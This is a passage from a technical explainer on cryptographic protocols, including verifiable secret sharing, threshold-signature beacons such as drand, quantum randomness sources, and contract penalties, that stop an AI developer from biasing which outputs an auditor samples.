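If trustees 1 and 2 compare shares, they find a slope of 2 − 11 = −9, which is 4 modulo 13. Subtracting this slope from 11 gives the secret, 7. Trustee 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 11 at x = 1. The secret would be 11 if the slope were 0 and 10 if it were 1, and each of the 13 possible slopes gives a different secret. Since the developer chose the slope at random, trustee 1's share reveals nothing about which secret is right.

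For a threshold of three, the developer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. With five trustees and

p(x) = 7 + 2x + x² (mod 13)

the shares are 10, 2, 9, 5 and 3. A formula called Lagrange interpolation tells the trustees how to weight their shares to get back to p(0). For trustees 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 9 = 33, which is 7 modulo 13

Trustees 2, 3 and 4 use the weights 6, −8 and 3 and get −45, which is also 7 modulo 13. Two trustees cannot narrow down the secret, because for each of the 13 possible secrets there is a curve of this form that fits both their shares. A threshold of t requires a polynomial of degree t − 1. In practice the prime has dozens of digits, so nobody can guess the secret.

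### Shares that anyone can check

The developer and the auditor each split a secret, which makes both of them *dealers*, and either may cheat. In the line example, suppose the developer gives trustee 3 the number 5 instead of 6. Trustees 1 and 2 still rebuild 7, but trustees 2 and 3 get 9. The seed now depends on which trustees respond, so a developer working with one of them can again choose between seeds. In *Scalable Bias-Resistant Distributed Randomness*, Syta, Jovanovic and colleagues identify bad shares as the flaw in a design that uses secret sharing without checks.

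Publicly verifiable secret sharing (PVSS) lets anyone check the shares while they are still encrypted. In an audit it would work like this:

1. Each trustee publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key.
2. The developer picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is its secret, computes one share for each trustee, and encrypts each share with that trustee's public key. The auditor does the same with its own secret.
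3. Both publish their encrypted shares, commitments to their polynomials, and a zero-knowledge proof for each share that it lies on the committed polynomial.
4. Everyone checks all the proofs. If one fails, the draw stops before anyone has revealed anything.
5. The developer and the auditor reveal their secrets.
6. If one of them doesn't, the trustees decrypt their shares of the missing secret and publish them, with proofs that they decrypted correctly. Any t valid shares are enough.

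Choi and colleagues set out the mathematics of a simple version by Berry Schoenmakers. It uses two public values, g and h, in a number system where raising a value to a power is easy but working out the power afterwards is infeasible. Trustee i has a private key x_i and the public key y_i = h^(x_i). The dealer publishes g raised to each coefficient of the polynomial, and encrypts the share p(i) as

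Y_i = y_i^p(i)

Anyone can combine the published coefficients into g^p(i) without learning p(i). In the example with the parabola, the coefficients are 7, 2 and 1, so the dealer publishes g^7, g^2 and g^1. For trustee 2, a checker computes

g^7 × (g^2)^2 × (g^1)^4 = g^15 = g^2

because exponents also wrap around at 13. The exponent is trustee 2's share, although with numbers of realistic size the checker could not read it. The dealer's proof shows that Y_2 contains the same exponent.

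Trustee i decrypts its share by raising Y_i to the power 1/x_i, which gives h^p(i). Combining t of these values with the Lagrange weights, this time as exponents, gives h^s, where s is the dealer's secret. The trustees never learn s, so the parties must compute the seed from h^s even when the dealer reveals s normally, to get the same seed in both cases.

### What a refusal now achieves

Suppose there are five trustees, and any three can recover a secret. The developer and the auditor have published valid shares, so the seed is fixed, though nobody knows it yet. The auditor reveals its secret. The developer computes the seed, sees that output 417 is in the sample, and withholds its own secret. Trustees 1, 2 and 4 then publish their decrypted shares of that secret, which let anyone compute the same seed, so output 417 stays in the sample. The developer's chance of a clean sample is 35% whether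 or not it reveals its secret, compared with 57% under plain commit and reveal with one restart.

The developer can still refuse earlier by never publishing valid shares. But it then knows only its own number and cannot tell whether refusing would help, so restarting the draw does not change its chances. Syta and colleagues explain that secret sharing forces a cheat to choose an action before knowing which action is favourable. They use the term *barrier* for the moment when the first honest participant discloses its shares. The draw may fail before the barrier, when nobody has seen the result, but it always finishes afterwards.

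The order of steps 4 and 5 therefore matters. If the auditor revealed its secret while the developer's shares were still missing or unchecked, the developer could choose its own number to get the sample it wanted.

### Why the two parties cannot hold the shares themselves

If the developer and the auditor hold the shares of each other's secrets without involving outsiders, there are only two holders, so the threshold can only be one or two.

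If one share is enough to recover a secret, the auditor can decrypt the developer's number as soon as the encrypted share is published, and the developer can do the same to the auditor. Whoever publishes second can read the other's number and then choose their own to produce almost any sample, which makes this less safe than plain commit and reveal.

If the threshold is two, rebuilding the developer's number requires the developer's share. A developer that withholds its number will also withhold its share, so whoever reveals last has the same power as before. Cleve's bound implies that two parties cannot avoid this problem by exchanging shares.

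A single trustee is enough in principle. The developer, the auditor and the trustee each hold a share of both secret numbers, and any two shares of a number are enough to rebuild it. None of them can read another's number alone, and if the developer refuses to reveal its number, the auditor and the trustee can rebuild it. But a trustee who secretly sides with the developer can help it read the auditor's number early. With more trustees, the developer has to win over more of them.

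### Choosing the threshold

With n trustees and a threshold of t, any t of them can rebuild a secret before they are supposed to. To block a recovery, enough trustees must refuse that fewer than t remain, which takes n − t + 1. For five trustees:

| Threshold | Trustees needed to read a secret early | Trustees needed to block a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
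| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Raising the threshold makes early reading harder and blocking easier. Choi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in different notation. Their t is the largest number of dishonest participants the protocol tolerates, so t + 1 shares rebuild a secret and n − t refusals block it. (The slides of Bonneau give t for reading and n − t for blocking, so one of the two figures is off by one under either convention.)

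Do and colleagues propose using secret sharing in Ethereum's random draw. Each of the 32 proposers in an epoch would split its signature among the other 31. If too few of them publish their shares, the network gets no random value and needs a backup. If dishonest proposers hold enough shares, they learn the result early and no longer need the last slots of the epoch to exploit it.

One reason to prefer a high threshold is that trustees who privately decrypt a secret leave no trace, while those who refuse to publish their shares can be identified. Bonneau notes that attacks on randomness are invisible, whereas attacks on a network's record of transactions are usually visible.

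A very high threshold makes recovery easy to block, though. With a threshold of five out of five, the developer needs only one trustee's help. It can wait for the auditor's reveal, compute the seed, and, if the sample is unfavorable, withhold its number and ask the trustee to withhold a share. If the contract then orders a new draw, the developer gets another chance at a favorable sample. An honest trustee whose server is down would also block recovery. Three out of five is a reasonable compromise, since recovering the number early or blocking its recovery then takes a majority of the trustees.

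### From RandShare to ALBATROSS

Researchers developed these methods mainly for networks in which every participant both contributes a number and holds shares of everyone else's. Much of their work has gone into reducing the network traffic this creates.

*RandShare*, the first of the designs by Syta and colleagues, is for small groups. To tolerate f dishonest participants, it needs at least 3f + 1 in total, so four are enough to withstand one. Each participant sends shares of its secret to the others, and they all vote on whether each set of shares is valid. Once they have settled every vote, they disclose the shares if more than f sets are valid, then rebuild the secrets and combine them. Participants therefore gain nothing by refusing to reveal their secrets, but outsiders cannot verify the result, which is a serious drawback when the audit is meant to convince the public. According to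 *SoK: Public Randomness* (Kavousi, Wang and Jovanovic, 2024), RandShare also depends on messages arriving in reasonable time, although its designers intended it for networks that do not guarantee this.

*RandHound*, by the same team, adds public verification and works with hundreds of servers. A client, such as a lottery association, announces the draw and divides the servers into groups, each of which uses PVSS internally. The client selects some of the secrets from each group and gets the servers to sign that selection before they release anything. In a test with 512 servers in groups of 32, Syta and colleagues needed about 240 seconds to produce a random value. Checking it took another 76 seconds and required a 4-megabyte transcript. They calculate that dishonest servers could stop such a draw with at most 0.08% probability.

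However, Choi and colleagues note that the client can see the random value and then abort. Announcing the draw in advance prevents the client from secretly running it several times, but it could still abort and blame a fault. If the developer acted as the client, it would regain the advantage of revealing last, so an audit using RandHound should give that role to someone else.

*SCRAPE* (Cascudo and David, 2017) reduced the work of checking one dealer's shares. In earlier schemes, this work grew with the number of participants multiplied by the threshold, as Bacho and Loss explain in *Adaptively Secure (Aggregatable) PVSS and Application to Distributed Randomness Beacons*. In SCRAPE, it grows only with the number of participants. The dealer commits to each share directly, and a checker tests whether a random combination of the shares cancels out, as it must if they all lie on one polynomial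 of the right degree.

The line from the first example shows the idea. For three evenly spaced points on a line, the first value minus twice the second plus the third is always zero. The shares were 11, 2 and 6, and 11 − 4 + 6 = 13, which is 0 modulo 13. With the false share of 5 in place of 6, the result is 12, which reveals the false share. SCRAPE performs its test on commitments, so the checker never sees the shares.

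When everyone cooperates, a SCRAPE draw is an ordinary commit and reveal, and the encrypted shares are only a backup. If participants withhold their secrets, the others need an extra round of messages and must use the shares to rebuild each missing secret separately.

HERB, short for Homomorphic Encryption Random Beacon, needs only one recovery however many participants withhold. The participants first create a joint public key whose private key exists only as shares. Each participant encrypts its number with the joint key, and anyone can merge the encrypted numbers into one. The key holders then decrypt only the merged result. In such an audit, the developer would have nothing left to reveal after posting its encrypted number. The drawback is that the key holders have to create a new joint key whenever the group changes or they suspect a theft.

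ALBATROSS extends SCRAPE to produce roughly n² random values in one run with n participants. Each dealer packs several secrets into a single polynomial, which lowers the number of dishonest participants the protocol can withstand. According to Kavousi and colleagues, that number is at most (n − l)/2 when each dealer shares l secrets. With 20 participants and four secrets each, the limit is eight.

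ALBATROSS opens all its values at once, but an audit needs only one seed. If the remaining values were saved for later audits, a developer would know next year's seed before committing to next year's outputs. A later version called GULL prevents this by releasing the values in stages.

Choi and colleagues compare how traffic grows with the number of participants, n. An entry of n³ means that doubling the participants multiplies the traffic by about eight. For RandHound, c is the size of each group.

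| Protocol | Traffic if all cooperate | Traffic in the worst case | Dishonest participants must number fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandShare | n³ | n⁴ | n/3 |
| RandHound | c²n | c²n² | n/3 |
| SCRAPE | n³ | n⁴ | n/2 |
| HERB | n² | n³ | n/3 |
| ALBATROSS, per value | n | n² | n/2 |
| SPURT | n² | n² | n/3 |
| OptRand | n² | n² | n/2 |

SPURT and OptRand, the two most recent protocols in the table, reduce traffic by having a leader merge everyone's contributions. A SPURT leader can halt the draw only before it knows the result, so halting doesn't help it cheat.

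These differences matter for networks with hundreds of participants, but an audit with two dealers and five trustees requires only ten encrypted shares. Syta and colleagues consider the problem relatively straightforward for groups of about ten. The parties can therefore choose a protocol based on other factors, such as whether outsiders can check the result and how often the trustees will change. Choi and colleagues consider HERB more efficient for a small group that stays the same, but they recommend PVSS if the members change. PVSS is therefore the better fit if each audit appoints its own trustees.

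### Trustees who turn during the draw, and slow dealers

Most security proofs for PVSS assume that the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts. A developer might instead watch how the draw is going before pressuring particular trustees. Bacho and Loss showed that several existing schemes, including those behind SPURT and OptRand, withstand this kind of attacker without modification. Traffic in these two beacons grows with n², while earlier beacons with the same protection needed at least n³. The proofs rely on an idealised model of the calculations an attacker can make, and they still require that the developer corrupt fewer than a half or a third of the trustees, depending on the network.

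Newer work concentrates on networks where messages can be delayed indefinitely. In *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing*, Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues (2026) programmed seven recent protocols in a common framework and tested them on the same platform. None was best on every measure. Protocols that take a shortcut when the dealer is honest performed excellently in fault-free runs but slowed sharply when the dealer misbehaved. The number of messages did not reliably predict how long a protocol took.

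In an audit, the dealer is the party under suspicion, so the relevant results are those for faulty dealers. The developer and auditor may not need such protocols if they can set a deadline of a day for each step, since a message a few seconds late would do no harm.

### The Oasis network's beacon

Oasis, a blockchain network, uses a design based on SCRAPE to elect committees from its members. Its earlier beacon took its randomness from the hash of the previous block. Oasis' *ADR 0007* (2020), which proposed the replacement, calls the earlier method "clearly insecure" because participants could manipulate it.

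Oasis' *Random Beacon* describes the replacement, in which the network selects participants for each draw from its validators, starting with those that have deposited the most money. In the commit phase, every participant publishes encrypted shares of a secret. In the reveal phase, each participant decrypts the shares it received from the others and publishes them. If enough do so, the network rebuilds the secrets and hashes them into the random value. A single setting determines both how many participants must contribute and how many shares are needed to rebuild a secret.

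Participants never reveal their own secrets, so recovery is the normal procedure rather than a backup. An audit could do the same, with the trustees recovering both secrets on the scheduled day. The developer would have nothing left to do after publishing valid shares. This would mean more work for the trustees, but the developer would have no reveal to withhold.

If too few participants publish their shares, the Oasis network disqualifies those responsible and restarts the draw. It may also bar them from future draws and take part of their deposits. A group large enough to block a recovery can exploit the restart. Its members can wait until the other t − 1 participants have published, combine those shares with one of their own to compute the result, and then decide whether to let the draw finish. This is the last-revealer attack again, but it now takes n − t + 1 participants instead of one,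 and they lose their places with each attempt.

### Who the trustees might be

A trustee only has to guard a private key, check some proofs and publish one or two decrypted shares on the day of the draw. Finding trustees that are independent of the developer, the auditor and each other is harder. Universities, accounting firms, standards bodies and consumer groups could all do the job, but a university whose researchers depend on the developer's grants might be a poor choice, and so might a firm that hopes to win the developer's next contract.

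The developer and the auditor could share the appointments. If each names two trustees and those four agree on a fifth, neither side's own nominees reach a threshold of three. The choice of the fifth trustee matters a great deal, because either side's nominees could read the other side's secret with that trustee's help. A larger panel would be less sensitive to a single bad appointment.

Having many trustees is not enough if one intruder can get into several of their systems. Choi and colleagues point out that the assumption of an honest majority has failed in practice, citing the $625 million hack of Ronin, a network connected with the game Axie Infinity, in 2022. Five trustees who keep their keys with the same cloud provider may offer little more protection than one.

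### If the developer wins over enough of them

If the developer secretly controls three of the five trustees, it can use them to decrypt the auditor's secret as soon as the auditor publishes its encrypted shares. How the developer can exploit the secret depends on timing, as Choi and colleagues observe for protocols of this kind. If it has not yet published its own shares, it can try one number after another until the sample contains none of the ten bad outputs. It can run this search on its own computer and is practically certain to get a clean sample, so an audit with corrupt trustees can be worse than one with no trustees.

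If the developer has to publish its shares first, the three trustees can still tell it the seed early, but it can no longer change its number. If the developer then refused to reveal its number, the trustees could still block the recovery, but they would be doing so in public. The auditor goes second in this order, and could misuse that position only with the help of three trustees of its own. As with plain commitments, the auditor is usually the safer party to go second.

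Trustees who only hold shares cannot stop the developer and the auditor from agreeing on their numbers in advance. In the published protocols, the participants who hold shares also contribute their own secrets. If the trustees in an audit do the same, one honest trustee's number makes the seed unpredictable to the developer and the auditor, unless enough of the other trustees help them read that number before they publish their own.

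## Taking the seed from a threshold-signature beacon

A developer and an auditor who don't want to recruit trustees for every audit can use a group that already publishes random values, such as the League of Entropy, the organisations that run the drand beacon. Its members also hold shares of a secret, but this secret is a signing key that they set up once and use for every value. They never reveal the key, only signatures made with it.

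### From a round number to a seed

drand publishes one value per numbered round. drand's *Cryptography* describes two ways of producing it, and the simpler one has four steps:

1. When a round is due, each operator signs the round number with its share of the key. The result is a *partial signature*.
2. The operators send one another their partial signatures.
3. Anyone who has collected a threshold of them combines them into the group's full signature.
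4. The hash of the full signature is the random value.

A *threshold signature* like this relies on the same arithmetic as Shamir's shares. Take the line from the trustees' example, p(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 13), with 7 as the signing key. Three operators hold the shares 11, 2 and 6, and any two of them can sign. If the round number hashes to 5, each operator multiplies its share by 5, which gives the partial signatures 3, 10 and 4. Operators 1 and 2 combine theirs with the weights 2 and −1:

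2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which is 9 modulo 13

Operators 2 and 3 use the weights 3 and −2:

3 × 10 − 2 × 4 = 22, which is also 9 modulo 13

Someone who held the whole key would get the same signature, since 7 × 5 is 35, which is 9 modulo 13. With numbers this small, anyone could recover the key by dividing 9 by 5 modulo 13. drand instead multiplies points on an elliptic curve, which is easy to do but should be infeasible to reverse.

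The scheme is called BLS, after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. Its curve also allows an operation called a pairing, written e, with which anyone can check a full signature σ against the group's public key S:

e(H(m), S) = e(σ, g)

Here H(m) is the hashed message and g is a fixed public point. The two sides match only if the signature and the public key were made with the same secret key, so the auditor can confirm that a seed is genuine without that secret key or the operators' help.

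### Why the last signer cannot choose

Under a given key, each message has exactly one valid BLS signature. Many other schemes allow more than one. ECDSA, for example, uses a fresh random number in every signature, so a signer could produce thousands of valid signatures on a single beacon round's number and publish the one whose hash gave a clean sample.

Suppose drand has 20 operators, 11 of whom must sign, and one of the 20 secretly works for the developer. Once ten others have sent their partial signatures, this operator can add its own, compute the seed before anyone else and see that output 417 is in the sample. It can then withhold its partial signature, but any of the nine remaining operators can take its place. The final signature will be the same because the key and the round number determine it before anyone signs. Under commit and reveal, a party that refuses to reveal its number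 changes the seed, because the seed is computed from every party's number.

If the developer also knocks nine honest operators offline, the other ten are one signature short, and the developer's operator holds the missing one. drand's *Security Model* describes this attack. The attacker can use the beacon value before the rest of the network has it and can choose when to release it, but cannot alter it.

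Seeing the seed early is harmless if the developer has already fixed its list. NoCherry bases its registration deadline on the round's scheduled time rather than on when the value appears, so delaying the value gives the developer no extra time to edit the list.

Any ten operators can also halt the beacon by refusing to take part, and any 11 can collude to compute its values in advance. Bonneau concludes that a dishonest majority can predict or stall the beacon but not manipulate it.

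Commit and reveal, with or without trustees, uses new secrets for every draw. drand adds no new randomness after its set-up and derives all its values from one key. Kavousi and colleagues distinguish such *pseudorandom* values, which look random only to someone with limited computing power, from truly random ones. The difference hardly matters for picking 100 outputs, as long as the key stays secret.

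### The operators and their record

drand runs several networks. Bonneau described one that publishes 256 bits every 30 seconds. A faster network called quicknet launched on 23 August 2023 and publishes every three seconds, on the same operators' machines, according to drand (2023). Quicknet is the one NoCherry uses.

Published counts of the operators differ. Bonneau's figures of 20 nodes and a threshold of 11 date from March 2025. drand's *Join us as a partner!* gives 15 independent organisations in the League, while League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* gives "over twenty". drand requires the threshold to exceed half the nodes, so a network of 15 nodes would need at least eight signatures.

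The threshold is a number of nodes, and one organisation may run several. Protocol Labs ran more than one node on drand's test network in 2024. Before relying on the beacon, the auditor should therefore ask how many organisations would be needed to reach the current threshold, and whether any of them has ties to the developer.

The main network had 100% uptime for the 90 days to 28 February 2026, according to League of Entropy's *DRAND network status*. The test network has had more trouble. *Retro on the drand testnet outage of Feb 21, 2024* (Romailler, 2024) explains how it lost its safety margin. The test network began with 12 nodes and a threshold of seven. Two nodes failed during the key set-up, one operator missed a software upgrade, and a new employee at another operator accidentally overwrote its keys, which left eight working nodes. Connection faults during an update then made the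 network fall behind for about 45 minutes.

No attacker was involved, yet this failure would count as suspicious under a contract that treats every failure that way. Romailler points out that the test network exists to expose such faults before they reach the main network.

Users can also have problems while drand is working. In September 2024, many computers on Filecoin, a data-storage network that takes its randomness from drand, fell out of sync because their software failed to verify drand's values. Filecoin's *Node out of sync / partial network outage* (2024) records that the developers responded by patching Filecoin's own software.

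### Setting up a key that nobody holds

If one person created the signing key and handed out the shares, that person could compute every future value. The operators avoid this by using *distributed key generation*. Each operator sends the others shares of a random secret and publishes commitments they can use to check those shares, much as the developer did with its trustees. An operator who receives a bad share complains, and the sender must publish the correct one or drop out.

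Each operator then adds up the valid shares it has received, and the total is its share of the signing key. The key itself is the sum of all the operators' secrets, but nobody ever computes it.

The last participant has an advantage here too. The commitments reveal what each secret contributes to the group's public key, so an operator who publishes after everyone else can try different secrets until the key has a property it wants, such as ending in 0. According to Katz's *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation*, most such protocols let a single dishonest participant either bias the key or block its creation. Katz also proves that no protocol with only one round of messages can produce an unbiased key, whatever the participants have set up beforehand, but two rounds are enough if most participants are honest.

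drand uses a protocol by Torben Pedersen that has this flaw, but it probably makes no difference to an audit. An operator who chooses the last digit of the public key still doesn't learn the private key. It can't work out what any future round will produce under one public key or another, so it has no way to prefer the key that would give the developer a clean sample.

The proof is not quite complete, however. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) showed that Pedersen's protocol is good enough for Schnorr signatures rather than BLS. drand's introduction to its cryptography says without qualification that the biased key is safe for threshold signing. But its security documentation says that nobody has strictly proved this for the mathematical assumption behind BLS, though drand's developers believe it holds.

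### If eleven operators collude

Eleven operators who pooled their shares could compute the value of any future round. On quicknet they could go straight to a round next June, because the message they sign contains only the round number. In drand's older *chained* mode, the message also includes the previous signature, so they could still reach that round but would take longer, because they would have to compute every round in between.

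Suppose they tell the developer the value that will select its sample. Under NoCherry's rule the seed also depends on the list, so the developer can keep changing a salt until the sample is clean, meaning it contains no bad outputs. Even with fifty bad outputs, about one list in 220 would give a clean sample, and a laptop would find one quickly. The developer then registers that list on time, and all nine of the auditor's checks pass.

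drand's documentation calls the beacon unbiasable even in this situation, because the colluding operators cannot change any value. This is true of the value but no comfort to the auditor, since a developer who knows the seed can fit the list to it. Karamuk and colleagues accordingly list it as an assumption that fewer than the threshold number of operators collude.

The operators can make gradual theft harder by *resharing*, in which they replace all their shares without changing the key. Shares from before and after a resharing can't be combined, so a thief who copied six in spring and five in autumn couldn't recover the key. Operators also need to delete their old shares, because 11 from the same period would still yield the key. drand recommends resharing often, and League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* is part of a plan to hold one ceremony per quarter in 2026.

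Anyone who has stolen the whole key can predict the beacon, even after resharing, until the operators create a new key from scratch. Bonneau considers it prudent to replace the key this way periodically. If trustees hold shares for a single audit, corrupt ones can spoil only that audit. But the developer would have to win over only three of five trustees, compared with 11 of drand's 20 operators, who have many other users watching them.

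### A weakness in the curve

An attacker who could calculate the private key from the public key would not need any operators' help. This became a more serious concern in December 2026. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports the foundation's warning that BN254, an elliptic curve used by privacy applications, is vulnerable to attacks from today's computers, though the foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. *Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that Ethereum's founder also said the cryptography its validators use is no longer comfortably safe.

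According to *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026), Buterin extended the warning to BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's validators use. drand uses the same curve, and its software also supports BN254.

Although Buterin does not claim that anyone has broken BLS12-381, an audit agreed now should avoid any drand network that runs on BN254, and should not rely on BLS12-381 alone if much depends on the result. Educated Guesswork's advice to combine several sources helps here, because a developer who could predict drand's output would still not know the other sources' values.

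### NIST's beacon and two quantum sources

NIST runs its beacon alone, so the beacon needs no threshold. The linked hashes protect old values from later changes but don't prove that a new value was random when NIST published it. Kavousi and colleagues give this lack of proof, along with the operator's power to withhold a value, as the main objection to any single operator. An insider could see a value early and tell the developer, or discard it and generate another.

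That risk may be acceptable for an ordinary commercial audit, since NIST has no obvious interest in which 100 chatbot replies an auditor reads. It would be harder to accept if the US government were a customer of the developer or the auditor worked for a rival state.

CURBy, a quantum beacon described in *Nature* in 2025, offers physical evidence that nobody knew its values beforehand. It measures entangled particles at two stations too far apart for a signal to pass between them during the measurement. The results are correlated more strongly than any instructions fixed in advance would allow. Jain, Mutreja and Roberts (2026), in *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate*, note that the argument depends on this lack of communication between the stations.

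This guarantees unpredictability better than drand does, because no stolen key would reveal next year's values. But the guarantee covers only the measurement, so an auditor who reads the published number afterwards also has to trust the record of how it got from the laboratory to the public. CURBy is also not a fully independent backup for drand, since Karamuk and colleagues note that it uses drand.

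Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, try to remove the need to trust an operator at all. Their method, published in July, hashes the latest block of a blockchain to generate a set of random programs, or *circuits*, for a quantum computer. The computer's owner runs them and must post the resulting strings of bits on the blockchain before a deadline. Anyone can then score the strings:

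score = N × (average probability of the strings) − 1

N is the number of possible strings, and each probability is the chance that a perfect quantum computer would produce that string. An ideal machine produces the likelier strings more often and scores about 1. Someone who made up the strings without running the circuits would score about 0. Someone could cheat by simulating the circuits on an ordinary computer, but the deadline is meant to be too short for that. A high score therefore shows that the strings contain fresh randomness, even if the owner is dishonest.

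Yeoh and colleagues rate randomness beacons as neither publicly verifiable nor safe against collusion. Anyone can check drand's signatures, but drand fails their stricter test of public verifiability, which requires that an outsider could be sure a value was fresh even if every operator were corrupt.

Checking the score in the quantum method requires simulating circuits on ordinary computers, and Jain and colleagues point out that the work grows exponentially. An auditor would probably have to hire a specialist to verify a seed produced this way, whereas drand's users can check theirs on a phone.

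Retries are a subtler problem. If everything that goes into the final value is public, the owner of the quantum computer can run the procedure privately, look at the value and start again if it dislikes the result. Jain and colleagues explain that this lets the owner fix a few bits of the value, and that no proof can prevent it when the checker adds no randomness. Their own protocol, a different one, keeps the loss as small as possible. If f is the share of all values that would suit a cheat and γ is the number of bits lost, the chance of getting one of them is at most

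2^γ × f

This protects a secret key very well, because f is tiny there. But in the running case f is 0.347, the share of seeds that give a clean sample. If only two bits are lost, the formula gives 1.39, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

Yeoh and colleagues guard against retries by adding a second random input that stays secret until the machine's owner has posted its strings. If nobody trusts the auditor to supply this input, it comes from the hash of the block in which the strings appear. The auditor must also use the first valid response after an agreed time, so the parties cannot run the procedure several times and keep the best result. But Yeoh and colleagues acknowledge that block hashes are open to some bias, and the owner can still decline to post anything.

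For most audits, drand is more practical than the quantum methods because it is free, already runs around the clock, and produces values that anyone can check immediately. The quantum methods would matter more to parties who fear that a majority of drand's operators could collude against them.

### What the contract has to say

The developer and the auditor should write the drand network's public key and one future round number into the contract, because drand has several networks with different keys and periods. They should set the deadline for fixing the list before that round.

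A vague time is dangerous. If the contract promised "a quicknet value from noon on Friday", the developer could choose among the 20 values published in that minute. With ten bad outputs, the chance that at least one of them gave a clean sample would be

1 − 0.653^20 = 0.9998

The developer and auditor also need to decide what happens if the round doesn't appear on time. The safest rule with drand is to wait for it. After an outage, drand's operators produce the missed rounds, and each round keeps its original number and scheduled time. Filecoin relies on this. Its miners stop producing blocks while drand is down, then use the late values for their scheduled times.

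Switching to the next available round would be a mistake. An attacker who held the last missing signature could see the value, keep the network down if the sample was unfavourable, and get a second draw, just as a last revealer could if allowed a restart. If the parties wait for the original round, the same attack only delays the audit.

NIST's beacon doesn't allow this remedy, because outsiders can't compute what a missing value would have been. The parties would have to use a later value or another source, so anyone who can see NIST's value and suppress it would get a second draw.

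Even with drand, the contract needs a date after which a named second source takes over, in case the network goes down and never returns. If that date is several weeks away, an attacker who wants to force the switch has to keep half the operators offline until then, while the operators try to move their machines out of reach. The list stays fixed throughout. Both sides should also test their software on a current drand value before the day of the draw, so that they don't mistake a fault like Filecoin's for a failed round.

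## Dealing with a missing reveal by penalty, delay or reveal order

Trustees and beacons depend on enough outsiders behaving honestly. A developer and an auditor who can't agree on which outsiders to trust can still weaken or remove the last revealer's advantage. They can penalize a refusal to reveal, use commitments that anyone can eventually force open, or control who reveals last.

### Deposits

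The most direct penalty is the loss of a deposit. As Bonneau describes it, each party hands over money with its commitment and gets the money back when it reveals. If a party doesn't reveal, it loses its deposit and the draw restarts. Mell and colleagues mention Randao, an Ethereum service that requires such a deposit. A program on a blockchain can hold the money and enforce the rule automatically, but a developer and an auditor could use an ordinary escrow account.

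A deposit deters a refusal only if it is larger than what the refusal is worth. Suppose a failed audit would cost the developer a $10 million contract. The auditor has revealed its number, and the developer sees that the sample includes output 417, which would fail the audit. If the developer reveals its own number, it loses the contract. If it refuses and the parties draw again, it has a 35% chance of a clean sample, worth $3.5 million on average, so a $1 million deposit would not deter it.

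Ethereum's own draw has the same weakness, since withholding can be profitable there despite the lost block reward.

Bonneau lists three drawbacks of deposits. They tie up money, they punish honest breakdowns as well as cheating, and it is hard to say how much a cheat could gain when many people use the same random value for different purposes. The last problem is milder in an audit, where the seed has only one use, but the auditor may still not know what a clean report is worth to the developer, who might need it for a licence or a share sale as well as a contract. A deposit large enough to worry a big AI company could also bankrupt a small auditor that had to match it.

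### Counting a missing reveal as a failure

The parties don't have to estimate the right deposit if refusing to reveal a secret has the same consequence as a bad sample. Karamuk and colleagues already treat abandoned draws and unopened outputs as failures, and a contract can treat a missing secret the same way. A developer who sees output 417 in the sample then fails the audit whether or not it reveals its secret.

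The developer might still prefer to withhold its number, because the auditor would then never read output 417, and a failure to reveal blamed on a lost file could look better in the press than the output itself. The published report should therefore record that the developer withheld its number after the auditor had revealed its own.

The rule also works only against the developer. If the auditor reveals last and withholds its number, failing the developer would reward the auditor for refusing. The contract has to penalise the auditor another way, such as making it forfeit its fee.

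Even a rule that removes the benefit of refusing may leave the developer willing to take its chances with a fair sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate how severe the consequences of failure must be. Let G be what the developer gains if a bad output escapes detection, R what it loses if the auditor catches it, and p the probability of detection. Cheating earns (1 − p)G − pR on average, so honesty is at least as profitable when

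p ≥ G / (G + R)

If the auditor reads 10% of the outputs, a single bad one has a 10% chance of being caught, so the developer's loss if caught must be at least nine times its gain from hiding the output. A developer that saves $1 million by hiding it would have to lose at least $9 million. If the auditor reads only 5%, the loss must be at least 19 times the gain.

Repeated draws greatly increase the loss needed to deter cheating. With g hidden attempts, the detection probability falls to p^g, and Karamuk and colleagues find that five attempts would require a loss 99,999 times the gain when p is 10%. Even a single restart after a refusal raises the required loss from nine to 99 times the gain.

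With ten bad outputs, the required loss is much lower. The detection probability is 0.653, so the loss must be about half the gain from hiding all ten if there is one draw, and about 1.3 times that gain if there is a choice of two.

The calculation assumes the developer cares only about its average profit. A manager who expects to leave the company before anyone discovers the problem may weigh the loss differently. Karamuk and colleagues add that the certainty of detection also matters in practice, so a larger penalty may not fully make up for a smaller sample.

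### Accidents and excuses

The auditor can't easily tell a lost secret from a withheld one, so the contract has to specify in advance how to treat accidental losses. Excusing them lets a dishonest developer get a second draw by faking a loss, but if none are excused, an honest developer can fail because of a broken disk.

The strict rule is fairer if each side has to keep a backup of its secret elsewhere, as Mell and colleagues propose. In an audit the secret is a single number, so the developer could leave a copy in a sealed envelope with its lawyers.

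The system that Mell and colleagues designed also differs from the restart, omit and cancel rules, because it waits for the missing value. The program accepts no other number from that participant, so a participant who refuses to reveal it stops the draw but doesn't get a second seed. A developer whose computer had really failed could fetch its backup and finish a few days late. An audit would need a deadline, after which the missing number counts as a failure.

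### Contributors with a name to lose

Educated Guesswork suggests relying on reputation, which works best if the last revealer gains nothing from a particular sample. An accounting firm could contribute a third number and reveal it last, so that the developer has to reveal before it can know the seed. The firm could still work out the seed first and then withhold its number, so the public has to trust that it won't do this to help a client.

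### Calculations that nobody can hurry

The remedies so far are meant to deter the last revealer from changing the seed, but the last revealer is still able to do it. Slow calculations can remove that ability.

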